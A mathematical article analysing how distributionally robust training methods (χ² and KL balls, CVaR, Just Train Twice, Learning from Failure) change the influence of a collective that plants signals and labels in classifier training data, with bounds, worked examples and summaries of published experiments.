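### A fixed penalty instead of a fixed radius

The picture changes if the developer fixes the penalty λ on the divergence and leaves the radius free. Suppose the losses all lie within a range of width B. With a χ² penalty, the ratio of an example is (ℓ−η)+/(2λ). Since the ratios average one, at least one example has a ratio of one or less. Any other example's loss is higher by at most B, so its ratio is at most 1 + B/(2λ), and

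b ≤ α · (1 + B/(2λ)).

With a KL penalty, a similar argument shows that the exponential weights can raise the collective's share to at most α · exp(B/λ). In both cases, as with CVaR, the share can grow only by a limited factor, and that limit does not depend on the collective's size.

For B = 1 and λ = 0.5, a χ² penalty can at most double a collective's share, so a collective of 1% stays at or below 2%. Substituting the general limit on the radius, B/λ = 2, into the χ² formula gives a valid but much looser bound of about 15%. It is looser because a small group adds little to the average loss even when all its members have high losses, so the worst Q increases its divergence only slightly to give the group more weight.

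Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit, so a model that is confidently wrong about the members' labels can make B very large. A developer who relies on these bounds would have to clip the loss at some maximum.

### Members whose data look ordinary

All the maximum shares in the tables assume that the learner can tell members' examples from the rest. But under the feature-only strategy, members whose label is not the target leave their résumés unchanged. These résumés count towards α, but no weighting rule can separate them from those of people outside the collective.

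To handle this case, let π(z) be the probability that an example z in the mixture came from a member, which is αP*(z)/Pα(z). A learner that puts weight on z puts the fraction π(z) of that weight on members, so the collective's share under Q is the average of π under Q. Finding the largest share is then the same problem as finding the worst-case loss, with π in place of the loss. For the χ² ball, the variance formula gives

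largest b = α + √(δ · variance of π),

provided that no weight becomes negative. The variance of π is α(1−α) if π is always zero or one, and smaller otherwise.

Suppose a fraction p of the population has the target label, and nobody outside the collective uses the signal. An example with the signal must have come from a member, and an unmarked example with the target label must have come from a non-member. Any other example came from a member with probability α. The variance of this membership probability across examples is pα(1−α). With α = 1%, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the collective's largest share is about 2.0%, compared with 4.1% if all members mark their data.

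But a smaller share does not mean that robust training boosts the strategy less. The distribution that attains the 2.0% is a mixture bP* + (1−b)P0 with b = 10.9%, so the reweighted data match what a collective of 10.9% would have produced with the same strategy. The learner has raised the marked résumés from 0.1% of the weight to about 1.1%. Most of the members' other résumés are indistinguishable from ordinary ones, so they keep the members' measured share low without counteracting the signal.

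Effective size and mixing proportion are therefore equal only when membership can be determined from the data. Proposition 3.1 of Ben-Dov and colleagues calls the mixing proportion an effective size, which conflicts with their earlier definition. In the feature-only example, a mixture with proportion b has an effective size of only α + p(b−α). The success guarantees of Hardt and colleagues depend on the mixing proportion, which is the size of the collective that would have produced the training data.

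The difference is clear in the extreme case where the rule changes nothing, so that P* equals P0 and every mixture of the two is identical to the observed data. The ball then contains mixtures with any proportion b, yet the members always hold exactly α of the weight and have no more influence than ordinary data. A developer worried about one mark can avoid the ambiguity by applying the upper bound to the share of data that carries the mark. In the feature-only example this share is 0.1%, and the χ² formula limits it to 1.1% after reweighting.

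### Competition from other errors

The largest share in the ball is not necessarily the share that training produces, because the worst Q favours high losses and not membership.

If the loss counts errors and the current model is wrong on all the members' examples and right on everything else, then maximising the loss is the same as maximising b. A collective of 1% with a readable signal then receives the full 4.1% of the weight in a χ² ball with δ = 0.1. Suppose instead that the model is also wrong on ordinary résumés that make up another 9% of the data. All the errors have the same loss, so they receive the same ratio. Together they make up 10% of the data, and the χ² formula gives them 19.5% of the weight. The collective is a tenth of this group, so it gets about 1.9%.

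With CVaR at κ = 0.1, the same ordinary errors leave the collective's share at 10%, because the errors make up exactly the worst tenth of the data and each has ten times its original weight. Some errors get less than the full weight only when errors exceed a tenth of the data. With a loss such as cross-entropy, some errors also have a higher loss than others, so if the model is more confidently wrong about the planted labels than about other people's, the collective's examples get the full weight first.

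Reweighting can also make a collective smaller. The inequality that limits b from above also limits it from below, and for small collectives the lower limit reaches zero at a small radius. In a χ² ball, a radius of α/(1−α) is enough to remove all the weight from a group of size α, provided that the group's data do not overlap with the rest. For a collective of 1%, that radius is about 0.01, whereas giving the collective all the weight takes a radius of 99. A collective whose examples the model already predicts well can therefore lose weight to other people's examples that the model predicts badly. Ben-Dov and colleagues use a similar reversal to explain why some two-stage training methods help small collectives and hinder large ones.

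## Whether a larger share changes the learned classifier

The ball around the observed data usually contains mixtures in which the collective's share is larger than α, and the success guarantee of Hardt and colleagues improves as the share grows. Ben-Dov and colleagues combine these two facts to explain why robust training can help a small collective. But the classifier follows the collective more closely only if training ends at a classifier fitted to such a mixture, the extra weight stays on the collective once the classifier starts to fit the collective's data, and the larger share changes some predictions.

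These conditions are easy to check when the collective submits a single text. Suppose every member replaces their résumé with the same stock text and claims the label "software developer". Suppose also that a tenth of the base résumés are already copies of that text, all with another label, so ξ = 0.1 and Δ = 1. An optimal classifier predicts the target label for the text when α exceeds 0.1(1−α), so the critical mass is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

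Suppose a learner can reweight whole groups, applying one ratio to all members' résumés and another to everyone else's. In a χ² ball with δ = 1, the collective's share can then rise from α to α + √(α(1−α)), which reaches 9.1% when α is about 0.7%. If robust training actually fitted the classifier to that mixture, the critical mass would fall by a factor of about thirteen.

### The distribution that training ends at

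The ball also contains many other distributions, including one that leaves out the collective and one that leaves out the opposing copies of the text. The second requires a radius of only about 0.11, and a classifier fitted to it would predict a single member's label.

A saddle point of robust training consists of parameters θ* and a distribution Q* in the ball, where θ* has the lowest average loss under Q* and no other distribution in the ball gives θ* a higher average loss. If a saddle point exists, the robust classifier is the one that ordinary training would learn from Q*. On a finite dataset, a saddle point exists if the loss is convex in θ and θ ranges over a closed, bounded and convex set.

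The worst-case distribution Q puts more weight on examples with higher loss. At a saddle point, the collective therefore keeps extra weight only if the final classifier θ* still predicts the members' labels worse than most other labels.

If the loss counts errors, there may be no saddle point. In the example with a collective of 5%, a classifier that keeps the base label for the stock text is wrong only on the members. The worst Q for this classifier raises the members' share from 5% to 26.8% and lowers that of the opposing copies from 9.5% to 7.3%. A classifier fitted to this Q would switch to the target label and be wrong only on the opposing copies. The worst Q for the new classifier gives the opposing copies 38.8% of the weight and the members 3.4%, so refitting brings back the base label and the cycle repeats.

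The robust learner minimises worst-case error, so it keeps the base label, which gives 26.8%, rather than switching, which gives 38.8%. An ordinary learner also keeps the base label, because its error is 5% if it keeps the label and 9.5% if it switches.

### Counting errors gives the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the two learners agree in general. This result is the strongest objection to the idea that an f-divergence ball amplifies a collective's influence.

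The 0–1 loss is one for an error and zero for a correct prediction, so the worst Q puts as much total weight as possible on the errors. The worst-case error therefore depends on the classifier only through its error rate e. It equals the largest share that the ball allows for a group of size e, which for χ² is e + √(δe(1−e)), capped at one.

The worst-case error also increases with the ordinary error e until it reaches one. Suppose a reweighting gives total weight b to one classifier's errors, and a second classifier makes more errors. Spreading b over the second classifier's errors makes the ratios more even and uses less of the radius, so the worst Q can give those errors more than b. Hence the classifier with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, as long as the latter is below one. This is the first theorem of Hu and colleagues. It holds for any class of deterministic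 classifiers, however restricted, and for a training sample as well as the full distribution.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter proof for CVaR, where the worst-case error is e/κ, capped at one. In both cases, a learner that minimises worst-case errors gives the collective the same influence it has under ERM. In the example, the critical mass stays at 9.1%. Validation doesn't change this either, because a developer who compares trained models by their worst-case error rate will choose the one with the lowest ordinary error rate.

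The theorem does not cover the case where the worst-case error reaches one. With a χ² ball of radius δ = 9, which covers every group of 10%, any classifier that is wrong on at least 10% of the data has a worst-case error of one. If every classifier in the class is wrong that often, they all have the same objective value, and the learner could pick one that favors the collective or one that goes against it.

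### Losses that measure confidence

Because 0–1 loss has no useful gradient, classifiers usually train on a surrogate such as cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the model is. Errors on members' examples can then have different losses from other errors, so the argument about equal errors no longer applies.

A second theorem by Hu and colleagues gives conditions under which, in this case, the robust classifier predicts the same label as the Bayes classifier for the original training distribution at almost every input to which the worst Q gives weight. At inputs without weight, some robust solutions may differ, but at least one solution agrees with the Bayes classifier everywhere. The theorem requires a differentiable f, a learner that knows the full distribution, and a model that can represent any (measurable) function of the input. The loss must treat the labels symmetrically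 and be classification-calibrated, which means that minimising its average without restricting the model gives the most probable label at each input. Logistic, hinge and exponential losses qualify for two labels, and softmax cross-entropy qualifies for more.

The reason can be seen at a single input where the target label has mass a and the opposing label has a larger mass s. For the robust classifier to predict the target label, that label must have the larger mass after reweighting, so its examples must have a higher ratio than the opposing ones. But such a classifier has a lower loss on the target label's examples, and the worst Q never gives a higher ratio to examples with a lower loss. So the robust classifier cannot predict the target label.

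During training, the members' examples have the higher loss as long as the predicted probability of the target is below one half, and the extra weight on them pushes that probability up. At one half, the losses are equal and so are the ratios. Only the original masses then matter, and the opposing label has the larger one.

For KL the result has a closed form. If the dual variable λ has its optimal value, minimising E[exp(ℓ/λ)] with cross-entropy gives the target label the odds

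(a/s)^(λ/(1+λ)).

When λ is large, the ball is small and the odds are the ordinary a/s. As λ shrinks, the odds approach one without crossing it. In the example with a 5% collective, a is 5% and s is 9.5%, so ordinary training predicts the target label with probability 34%. The probability rises to 42% with λ = 1 and to 47% with λ = 0.25.

CVaR doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition on f, and in the example this leads to a tie. With κ = 0.1 and zero loss on all other résumés, the CVaR solution is exactly one half, so tie-breaking or a small disturbance decides the label.

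Robust training can therefore greatly raise the model's confidence in the planted label without changing which label is most probable. This matters if a platform adds every tag whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 40%, the collective of 5% fails under ordinary training but succeeds under the KL objective with λ = 1.

### Restricted models

Real models can't choose their prediction at each input independently. Hu and colleagues prove a third theorem for any differentiable model with a single output score, including linear models and neural networks. If robust training with some loss converges to parameters θ*, then θ* is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss multiplies the original gradient by the worst-case weight, which never decreases as the original loss grows.

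For example, with the logistic loss ℓ and a KL penalty of λ = 1, robust training is exactly equivalent to minimising the ordinary average of the exponential loss. This is because robust training minimises log E[exp(ℓ)], and exp(ℓ) is one plus the exponential loss.

Hu and colleagues show that the steeper loss is still convex and classification-calibrated under a mild condition, and conclude that robust training, like ERM, targets the classifier that is best on the training distribution. But when the model is restricted, two calibrated losses can produce different classifiers. A steeper loss gives more weight to examples that the model fits badly, and a restricted model still fits some of these examples badly at the end of training.

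Suppose half of the base résumés mention programming (u = 1), the other half don't (u = −1), and the base label always follows u. Members of the collective add a dash (s = 1) that nobody else uses, and all of them claim the target label. A classifier scores each résumé by wu + vs, where |w| + |v| is at most 3, and predicts the target label if the score is positive. A marked résumé that doesn't mention programming scores v − w, so the classifier predicts the target label for it only if v is larger than w.

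With the average logistic loss, v exceeds w only when the collective is larger than about 27%, whereas about 1.5% is enough with CVaR at κ = 0.05. For a collective of 2%, ordinary training gives w = 3 and v = 0, so the dash has no effect. CVaR training gives w ≈ 1.33 and v ≈ 1.67, so everybody who adds the dash gets the tag. The extra weight persists because the limit on w and v prevents the model from fitting the members without programming as well as everyone else. Their loss at the solution is still 0.54, compared with 0.23 for ordinary résumés.

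This is consistent with the result for 0–1 loss. Any classifier with v > w > 0 makes no errors on the training data, so an ordinary learner that minimized the number of errors would also pick one of these. Robust training makes a difference here because the loss depends on the classifier's confidence, which can't be high on every example.

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, robustly trained linear models did learn different classifiers from ERM. The researchers trained on eight datasets with cross-entropy and a KL ball of radius 0.5, and repeated four of them with coarser labels. The robust models had a higher ordinary error rate in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.1 and 10.5 percentage points. Hu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to outliers may be the cause. None of the datasets contained a collective, but the same sensitivity would help a collective whose labels conflict with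 the rest of the data.

### Weights that cannot follow the losses

The equalising effect also requires that the worst Q can reweight each example separately as the classifier changes. Several training methods prevent this.

Group-based sets, such as the one in group DRO, tie together the weights of examples in the same group. Hu and colleagues propose an f-divergence ball over the total weights of developer-defined categories, and their theorems no longer hold for such a set. Suppose the platform's categories in the stock-text example separate the members from everyone else, and the set is a χ² ball with δ = 1 over the two categories. If the classifier keeps the base label, it is wrong on all the members, so its worst-case error is the largest share the set allows them, α + √(α(1−α)). If it switches to the target label, it is wrong on a tenth of the other category and never on the members,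 so its worst-case error is 10%. The learner switches once α exceeds about 0.85%. In this example, robust training therefore lowers the critical mass by roughly the factor expected from group-wise reweighting, even with 0–1 loss.

In the opposing case, only 10% of the non-members' résumés are errors, and Q cannot raise their weight without also raising the weight of the correct 90%. An f-divergence ball over individual examples can raise the weight of the errors alone. Hu and colleagues measured how much difference the groups make on ordinary data. On a letter-recognition dataset with the class labels as categories, the worst-case error over reweighted categories was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for the ball over examples and 22.5% for the group-based method. The ordinary error rates were 14.3%, 15.2% and 19.3%.

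Frozen weights have a similar effect. Some methods train a first classifier, multiply the weight of the examples it misclassifies by a fixed factor, and then train a second classifier with the new weights. In the stock-text example with a collective of 5%, the first classifier misclassifies only the members. A factor above 1.9 gives them more weight than the opposing 9.5%, so the second classifier predicts the target label. The members keep their extra weight even after the second classifier fits them.

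A larger share speeds up learning, so it can change the classifier if training stops early. Suppose only the collective's data contain the signal, a marked input starts with a score of −3 for the target label, and gradient descent on the logistic loss adjusts that score alone. The score then rises at a rate of b/(1+e^score), where b is the collective's share of the weight, and turns positive after a time of about 3.95/b. A χ² ball with δ = 0.1 allows a collective of 1% a share of at most 4.1%, which would reduce the time to about a quarter of that for a 1% share if the learner maintained it. If training stops between these two times, the collective succeeds only with the larger share.

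The stopping point also matters when the classifier goes back and forth between two groups, as in the stock-text example. Ben-Dov and colleagues describe this behaviour for methods that keep recomputing the weights. The developer needs a rule for choosing which round to keep, usually based on validation data.

The objection also doesn't apply to a classifier that randomises its predictions, because its expected loss on an example can lie anywhere between zero and one. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with five classifiers that are each 90% accurate, with at least four correct on every example. At κ = 0.1, each classifier alone has a CVaR error of 100%, but picking one of the five at random for each prediction lowers it to 20%. In the stock-text example with a collective of 5% and κ = 0.05, the best randomised classifier labels the stock text by a fair coin toss. The collective's success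 rate is then 50%, compared with zero under ordinary training.

### A success bound for weighted data

When the weights are fixed, training on them is ordinary training on a different distribution, and the pointwise comparison from Hardt's theorem applies to the reweighted masses. Ben-Dov and colleagues obtain the following bound. For a classifier that is optimal on the weighted data,

S ≥ 1 − ((1−b)/b) · (Δξ + c),

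where b is the effective collective size. The correction is the average over x from P* of

c = E[ Δʷx P0ʷ(x)/P*ʷ(x) − Δx P0(x)/P*(x) ].

The superscript w marks quantities computed after reweighting the base data and the collective's data separately and rescaling each to sum to one. The last denominator should be P*(x), as in the paper's appendix, but the main text has P(x).

Without c, the formula would be Hardt's bound with b in place of α. The correction c is needed because weights can also change how much of the base data opposes the collective at the signal. It is zero when the learner reweights whole groups, which leaves the distribution within each group unchanged. Ben-Dov and colleagues also give a condition under which c is at most zero. If reweighting leaves the label gap Δx unchanged, the condition is that, at each input on the signal, an opposing example's weight divided by the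 base average is no higher than a member's example's weight divided by the collective's average.

Leaving out c can produce a false guarantee. In the stock-text example with α = 5%, suppose the learner multiplies the weight of every copy of the text by 10, regardless of its label. The collective's share rises from 5% to 21.7%, and the formula without c would guarantee a success of 64%. The actual success is zero, because the opposing copies also become ten times heavier and still outweigh the members' copies by 9.5 to 5. Here c is about 0.43, and the corrected bound is −0.9, which guarantees nothing.

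The share b actually cancels out of the comparison. If all the base data at an input x oppose the target label, the collective wins there when

α · r*(x) · P*(x) > (1−α) · r0(x) · P0(x),

where r* is the ratio for members' examples at x and r0 is the ratio for the opposing examples at x. Only the ratio between these two weights matters. Raising the collective's share by taking weight from unrelated résumés does nothing for an optimal classifier. This is also how the second theorem of Hu and colleagues fits in, because at the point where the classifier would change its mind, the two losses are equal and r* equals r0.

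### Signals that nobody else uses

If the base data never contain the signal (ξ = 0), the right side of this comparison is zero, as with ordinary training. An optimal classifier then predicts the target label whether the collective has 0.01% or 50% of the weight.

Capping the collective's share therefore doesn't limit its success. A developer might choose a χ² radius of 0.16, which keeps a 1% collective's share below 5%. But against an optimal classifier and with an unused signal, the collective already succeeds completely at 1%, and it would still do so if reweighting cut its share to 0.1%. A larger share can change the predictions only if the ordinary share is too small for the collective to succeed. For the stock text, that means a collective below 9.1%.

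The exception is a share of exactly zero. χ² and CVaR give no weight to examples with losses below the threshold η, and the training objective then doesn't fully determine the predictions for the members' inputs. For two labels and cross-entropy, this makes little difference if the model is unrestricted. Predicting a probability of one half everywhere gives a robust loss of log 2, so η is at most log 2 at the optimum. Any example with a loss below η therefore has a predicted probability of more than one half for its own label and is classified correctly. With more labels, the threshold can be higher, and the classifier may be wrong on examples with zero weight.

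A restricted model may not learn an unused signal. In the example with the limit on w and v, ordinary training did not learn the signal from a collective of 2%. For such models, the collective's share does affect the learned classifier, and it's possible to limit how far the collective can move the parameters.

### How far the parameters can move

Suppose every example's loss lies between 0 and B and is μ-strongly convex in θ, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as (μ/2)‖θ‖². Adding a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² to a convex loss makes it μ-strongly convex, and restricting θ to a bounded convex set keeps the loss bounded. Let θ0 minimise the CVaR loss on the base distribution P0, and let θα minimise it on the mixture Pα.

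At any fixed θ, the two CVaR objectives differ by at most αB/κ. This follows from the dual form of CVaR given above, the smallest value of η + E[(ℓ−η)+]/κ over all η, which *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) also uses. The best η lies between 0 and B, and for any such η the excess (ℓ−η)+ also lies between 0 and B. Replacing a fraction α of the base data can therefore change the average excess by at most αB, and dividing by κ gives the bound.

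Since θα is the minimiser on the mixture, its CVaR on the base distribution can exceed that of θ0 by at most twice this difference, 2αB/κ. CVaR is a maximum of averages of μ-strongly convex losses, so it is μ-strongly convex as well, and moving from θ0 to θα must raise the base objective by at least (μ/2)‖θα−θ0‖². Combining the two gives

‖θα − θ0‖ ≤ 2√(αB/(κμ)).

Using strong convexity at both minimisers improves the factor 2 to √2.

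For ERM there is a simpler bound if all gradients have length at most G. When θ0 lies inside the permitted set, the base gradient there is zero, so the average gradient on the mixture at θ0 has a length of at most αG. Strong convexity then gives

‖θα − θ0‖ ≤ αG/μ.

Making a collective a hundred times smaller divides the ERM bound by 100 but the CVaR bound by only 10, because the CVaR bound grows with the square root of the collective's share. That square root comes from a weaker assumption about the loss, so it is not evidence that CVaR is far more sensitive to tiny collectives. With κ = 1, CVaR is the average loss, and the first argument gives ERM a bound of 2√(αB/μ), which also has a square root.

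CVaR has a linear bound too if the gradients are bounded. At θ0, the worst-case weights on the base data make the average gradient zero. Adding the collective gives its examples a share of at most α/κ and takes at most about the same amount from the base examples. The average gradient at θ0 is therefore at most 2αG/κ, and

‖θα − θ0‖ ≤ 2αG/(κμ).

Under the same assumptions, CVaR has roughly the same effect as multiplying the collective's size by 1/κ or 2/κ, which is consistent with the cap of 1/κ on every weight.

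Suppose the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is half the squared distance from θ to the data point, all base points are at 0 and the collective's are at 1. Then μ = 1, G = 1 and B = 0.5. A collective of 1% moves the ERM solution from 0 to 0.01. With κ = 0.1, it moves the CVaR solution from 0 to 0.1, while the linear bound is 0.2 and the square-root bound is about 0.45. For a collective of 0.01%, the CVaR solution moves by 0.001, and the two bounds are 0.002 and about 0.045.

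Unlike a cap on the share, a limit on how far θ can move restricts the collective's success. If a linear classifier's inputs have length at most R, even with the signal, no score can change by more than R times the distance θ moves. The collective therefore can't win a marked résumé whose score under θ0 is on another label's side of the decision boundary by more than this amount. With R = 1, G = 1, μ = 1 and κ = 0.1, a collective of 1% can win only those marked base résumés whose score under θ0 is above −0.2. This holds for every signal, including one that never appears in the base data.

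These conditions are hard to meet, however. Neural network losses aren't strongly convex, and a small μ makes the bounds useless. The argument also fails for heavy-tailed losses. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that a single observation can then change which model minimises CVaR on the sample, even if the best model for the full distribution is unique and clearly better than the others. The probability of this falls only polynomially with the sample size.

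## What reweighting algorithms did in experiments

The bounds on parameter movement do not cover neural networks, so evidence about these networks has to come from training runs. Ben-Dov and colleagues planted signals in data and trained on it with three algorithms that give extra weight to badly predicted examples: Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and CVaR-DRO. Only CVaR-DRO is designed to minimise a worst-case loss over a set of reweightings. The other two are simpler, but all three are meant to raise accuracy on groups for which ordinary training works poorly.

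### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the following method, known as JTT:

1. Train an identification model by ERM, but stop after T passes over the data.
2. Collect all the training examples that this model misclassifies. They form the error set.
3. Train a final model by ERM on a dataset that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.

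Here λ is a multiplier on weights, not the penalty λ in the earlier formulas. The early stop matters because a large network trained for long enough fits every example, which leaves the error set empty. The developer chooses T and λ by comparing final models on validation data.

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water, so a model can do well by using the background. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, and ERM classified 72.6% of such images in the test set correctly. With T = 60 and λ = 100, JTT raised accuracy on the worst-off group to 86.7% but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3%.

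The identification model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, and they made up 19.1% of the error set. A collective's examples can enter the error set the same way. If the identification model has not learned the planted signal, it predicts the members' original labels and gets most of their planted labels wrong.

### The collective's share of the weight under JTT

The effective size under JTT, which is the collective's share of the total weight, depends on two error rates of the identification model. Let p be its error rate on the members' examples and q its error rate on all the training data. A misclassified example has weight λ and any other example has weight 1. The average weight is therefore λp + 1 − p among members and λq + 1 − q overall, which gives

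b = α(λp + 1 − p)/(λq + 1 − q).

This is Proposition 3.2 of Ben-Dov and colleagues. Suppose the collective supplies 5% of the data, λ is 20, and the identification model is wrong on 90% of the members' examples and 10% of all examples. The members' average weight is then 18.1 and the overall average is 2.9, so the collective's share rises to about 31%. If the model is instead wrong on 2% of the members' examples and 6% of all examples, the members' average weight is 1.38 and the overall average is 2.14, so the share falls to about 3%.

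It is easier to see what matters if e, the error rate on non-members, replaces q. The formula then becomes

b/(1−b) = α/(1−α) · (1 + (λ−1)p)/(1 + (λ−1)e).

For any λ above one, the collective gains weight if p exceeds e and loses weight if p is below e, and λ affects only the size of the change. JTT multiplies the collective's odds by at most λ, which happens when p = 1 and e = 0. With the λ of 100 Liu and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, a collective of 1% could reach about 50% of the weight. With the λ of 6 they chose for two text datasets, it would stay below 6%.

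The formula applies to any group. The figures above for waterbirds on land imply that the identification model misclassified about 5.5% of all training images. With λ = 100, this group's share of the weight rises from 1.2% to about 16%.

JTT is also closely related to an f-divergence ball. If the loss counts errors, the worst Q in a ball gives all errors one high density ratio and everything else one low ratio, and JTT does the same with the identification model's errors. In the example with λ = 20 and q = 0.1, the ratios are about 6.9 and 0.34 and their variance is 3.9, so the final model trains on the worst Q for the identification model in a χ² ball of radius 3.9. That ball would allow a collective of 5% a share of 48% if the identification model were wrong on all the collective's members and on nobody else. The collective in the example gets only 31% because it shares the extra weight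 with other people's errors.

But JTT does not recompute Q as the model changes, so the equivalence between robust and ordinary training under 0–1 loss does not apply to it.

Ben-Dov and colleagues construct an example in which a two-stage learner of this kind gives a collective complete success despite opposing data. Every input has two features with ten possible values each, and in the base data either feature alone determines whether the label is positive or negative. The collective supplies 10% of the data, and its members set the second feature to a fixed value C that normally goes with the positive label, but claim the negative label. The first-stage classifier looks only at the first feature, so it misclassifies only the members whose first feature indicates a positive label. The learner then memorises their labels, and everybody who sets the second feature to C gets the negative label.

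Hardt's theorem guarantees the collective only 10% success against an optimal classifier here, but the exact figure is 50%. For half of the inputs, the first feature also indicates a negative label. The base data never combine such a value with C, so nothing in them conflicts with the collective's examples. For the other half, the conflicting base data outweigh the collective's examples by 1.8 to 1. By the same calculation, the collective would also succeed completely without memorisation if the learner multiplied the weight of the errors by more than 1.8 and then trained an optimal classifier.

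### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time, updating both on every batch. One is deliberately biased towards whatever is easy to learn, and its failures determine how much weight each example gets in training the other, debiased network.

The biased network minimises a modified cross-entropy, (1 − π^τ)/τ, where π is the probability it gives to an example's label and τ is a setting between zero and one. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by π^τ. With τ = 0.5, an example whose label has probability 0.9 keeps 95% of its cross-entropy gradient, and one whose label has probability 0.01 keeps 10%. Training therefore reinforces the network's existing predictions, and the network learns little from examples that contradict them.

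The debiased network minimises ordinary cross-entropy with the weight

w = ℓB/(ℓB + ℓD)

on each example, where ℓB and ℓD are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and the debiased network on it. The weight is close to one if only the biased network fails, and close to zero if only the debiased network does.

Suppose a collective supplies 5% of the data. The biased network has a loss of 3 on the members' examples and 0.05 on all others, while the debiased network, which has learned nothing yet, has a loss of 0.7 on every example. Each member's example has a weight of 0.81 and every other example a weight of 0.07, so the collective holds about 39% of the total weight. Once the debiased network's loss has fallen to 0.1 on every example, the weights are 0.97 and 0.33. The collective's share has fallen to 13%, but its members' examples still count about three times as much as the others. Under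 a worst-case Q, all examples would have equal weight by then, because the current model has the same loss on each of them.

If the biased network does learn the planted signal, the effect reverses. When its loss on the members' examples is 0.02 and the debiased network's loss is back at 0.7, each example has a weight of 0.03, and the collective's share is only about 2%.

Whether this happens depends on how easy the signal is to learn. Nam and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images of handwritten digits in which the colour matched the digit 99% of the time. A network trained to recognise the digit relied on the colour, and it was 50% accurate on a test set without that correlation, compared with 96% for a network trained on data without it. A network trained to recognise the colour was not affected by the digits. When only 0.5% of the training images broke the pattern, their debiasing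 method raised accuracy in recognising digits from 35% to 63%. A tiny group of exceptions, such as a small collective whose labels contradict the usual pattern, can therefore change the debiased network a great deal.

### Small collectives gain and large ones lose

Ben-Dov and colleagues compared JTT and Learning from Failure with ERM on a synthetic dataset with two features and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The collective's members followed the feature-label strategy. The classifier was a small network with three hidden layers for the synthetic data and ResNet-50, a standard image network, for the photographs. The researchers repeated each run with several random seeds.

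On both datasets, small collectives had more success under the reweighting methods than under ERM. Larger collectives had more success under ERM, starting at a size of about 20% on the synthetic data and about 10% on CIFAR-10.

A larger share of the weight can help a collective when training has not fully learned its signal or when ordinary data compete with that signal. JTT's formula explains why a small collective can have a larger share than a big one.

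This happens because the members' error rate p depends on α. A small collective hardly affects the identification model, which gets most of the planted labels wrong. As the collective grows, the model learns the signal before training stops, and p falls towards zero. The model still makes ordinary errors on non-members' data, so p eventually drops below their error rate e. The table illustrates this for λ = 20 and e = 6%, using assumed values of p that fall as the collective grows.

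| Collective size α | Identification model's error on members, p | Effective size b |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 31% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 26% |
| 20% | 0.02 | 14% |

A 5% collective ends up with more than twice the effective size of a 20% collective, but the last row is the only one where JTT gives the collective less weight than ERM would.

If this explanation is right, the collective size at which the advantage disappears shouldn't depend on λ. Raising λ from 20 to 100 should increase both the gains for small collectives and the losses for large ones, but leave the crossover in about the same place. Training the identification model for longer should move the crossover to smaller collectives, if the model learns the signal faster than it removes its ordinary errors.

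The formula explains the direction of the reversal that Ben-Dov and colleagues observed, but the size of the drop also depends on how well the final model learns from a given share.

### CVaR-DRO during training

CVaR-DRO applies the batch method of Levy and colleagues to CVaR, so each gradient step uses only the highest-loss fraction κ of a random batch. An example that was left out is used again if its loss rises enough.

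Liu and colleagues tracked which examples CVaR-DRO selected on Waterbirds, with κ = 0.2. JTT's fixed error set included nearly 90% of the waterbirds on land. The proportion selected by CVaR-DRO went up and down, at some points falling to only 20%. CVaR-DRO's final accuracy on the worst-off group was 75.9%, not much better than ERM's.

They also modified JTT so that it recomputed the error set during the final training. Accuracy on the worst-off group was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes over the data, but fell to 77.1% with an update every 10 passes, even though they retuned the other settings for each interval. Keeping the weights fixed was evidently an important part of JTT's advantage on this dataset.

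The same instability affects a collective. When Ben-Dov and colleagues trained with CVaR-DRO on Waterbirds with a collective of 30%, the collective's success varied widely from one epoch (a pass over the data) to the next. The cap on the weights could explain this. If κ is 0.2, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the selected fifth of the data can consist entirely of members' images at one point in training and contain none at another. The model then alternates between fitting the collective and fitting everybody else.

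The collective supplied 30% of the training data but had no success when the researchers kept the model from the epoch with the highest accuracy on validation data that included none of the collective's examples.

Ben-Dov and colleagues then varied the collective's share of the validation set from zero to one on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, while holding its share of the training set at 0.1% or 10%. With CVaR-DRO, the collective's success followed its share of the validation set, but with ERM that share made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, a collective that supplied 10% of the training data had almost complete success under ERM, whereas one that supplied 0.1% never exceeded 40%, even when it controlled the entire validation set. ERM had produced no epoch in which the small collective did better, so the validation data could not select one.

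### Why the validation data can decide

Proposition 3.3 of Ben-Dov and colleagues relates validation accuracy to success. It is about an idealised version of CVaR-DRO that starts with the Bayes classifier for the observed mixture Pα. In each round, the algorithm finds the worst Q in the ball for the current classifier and replaces the classifier with the Bayes classifier for Q. At the end it returns the round that does best on validation data. (The last line of the printed algorithm selects the highest validation loss, which must be a slip.)

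Let β be the collective's share of the validation data, which then have the distribution βP* + (1−β)P0. Under the feature-label strategy every example from P* has the signal and the target label, so a classifier's accuracy on P* is the collective's success S. Write A0 for its accuracy on the base distribution, AV for its accuracy on the validation data and Aα for its accuracy on the training mixture. Then

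AV = βS + (1−β)A0 and Aα = αS + (1−α)A0.

Solving the equation for Aα for A0 and substituting the result into the equation for AV gives

AV = ((β−α)/(1−α)) · S + ((1−β)/(1−α)) · Aα.

Now compare any classifier f with the Bayes classifier fα for the mixture. No classifier has a higher accuracy than fα on the mixture, so replacing fα by f cannot increase the last term. If β is larger than α, it follows that

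S(f) − S(fα) ≥ (1−α) · (AV(f) − AV(fα))/(β−α).

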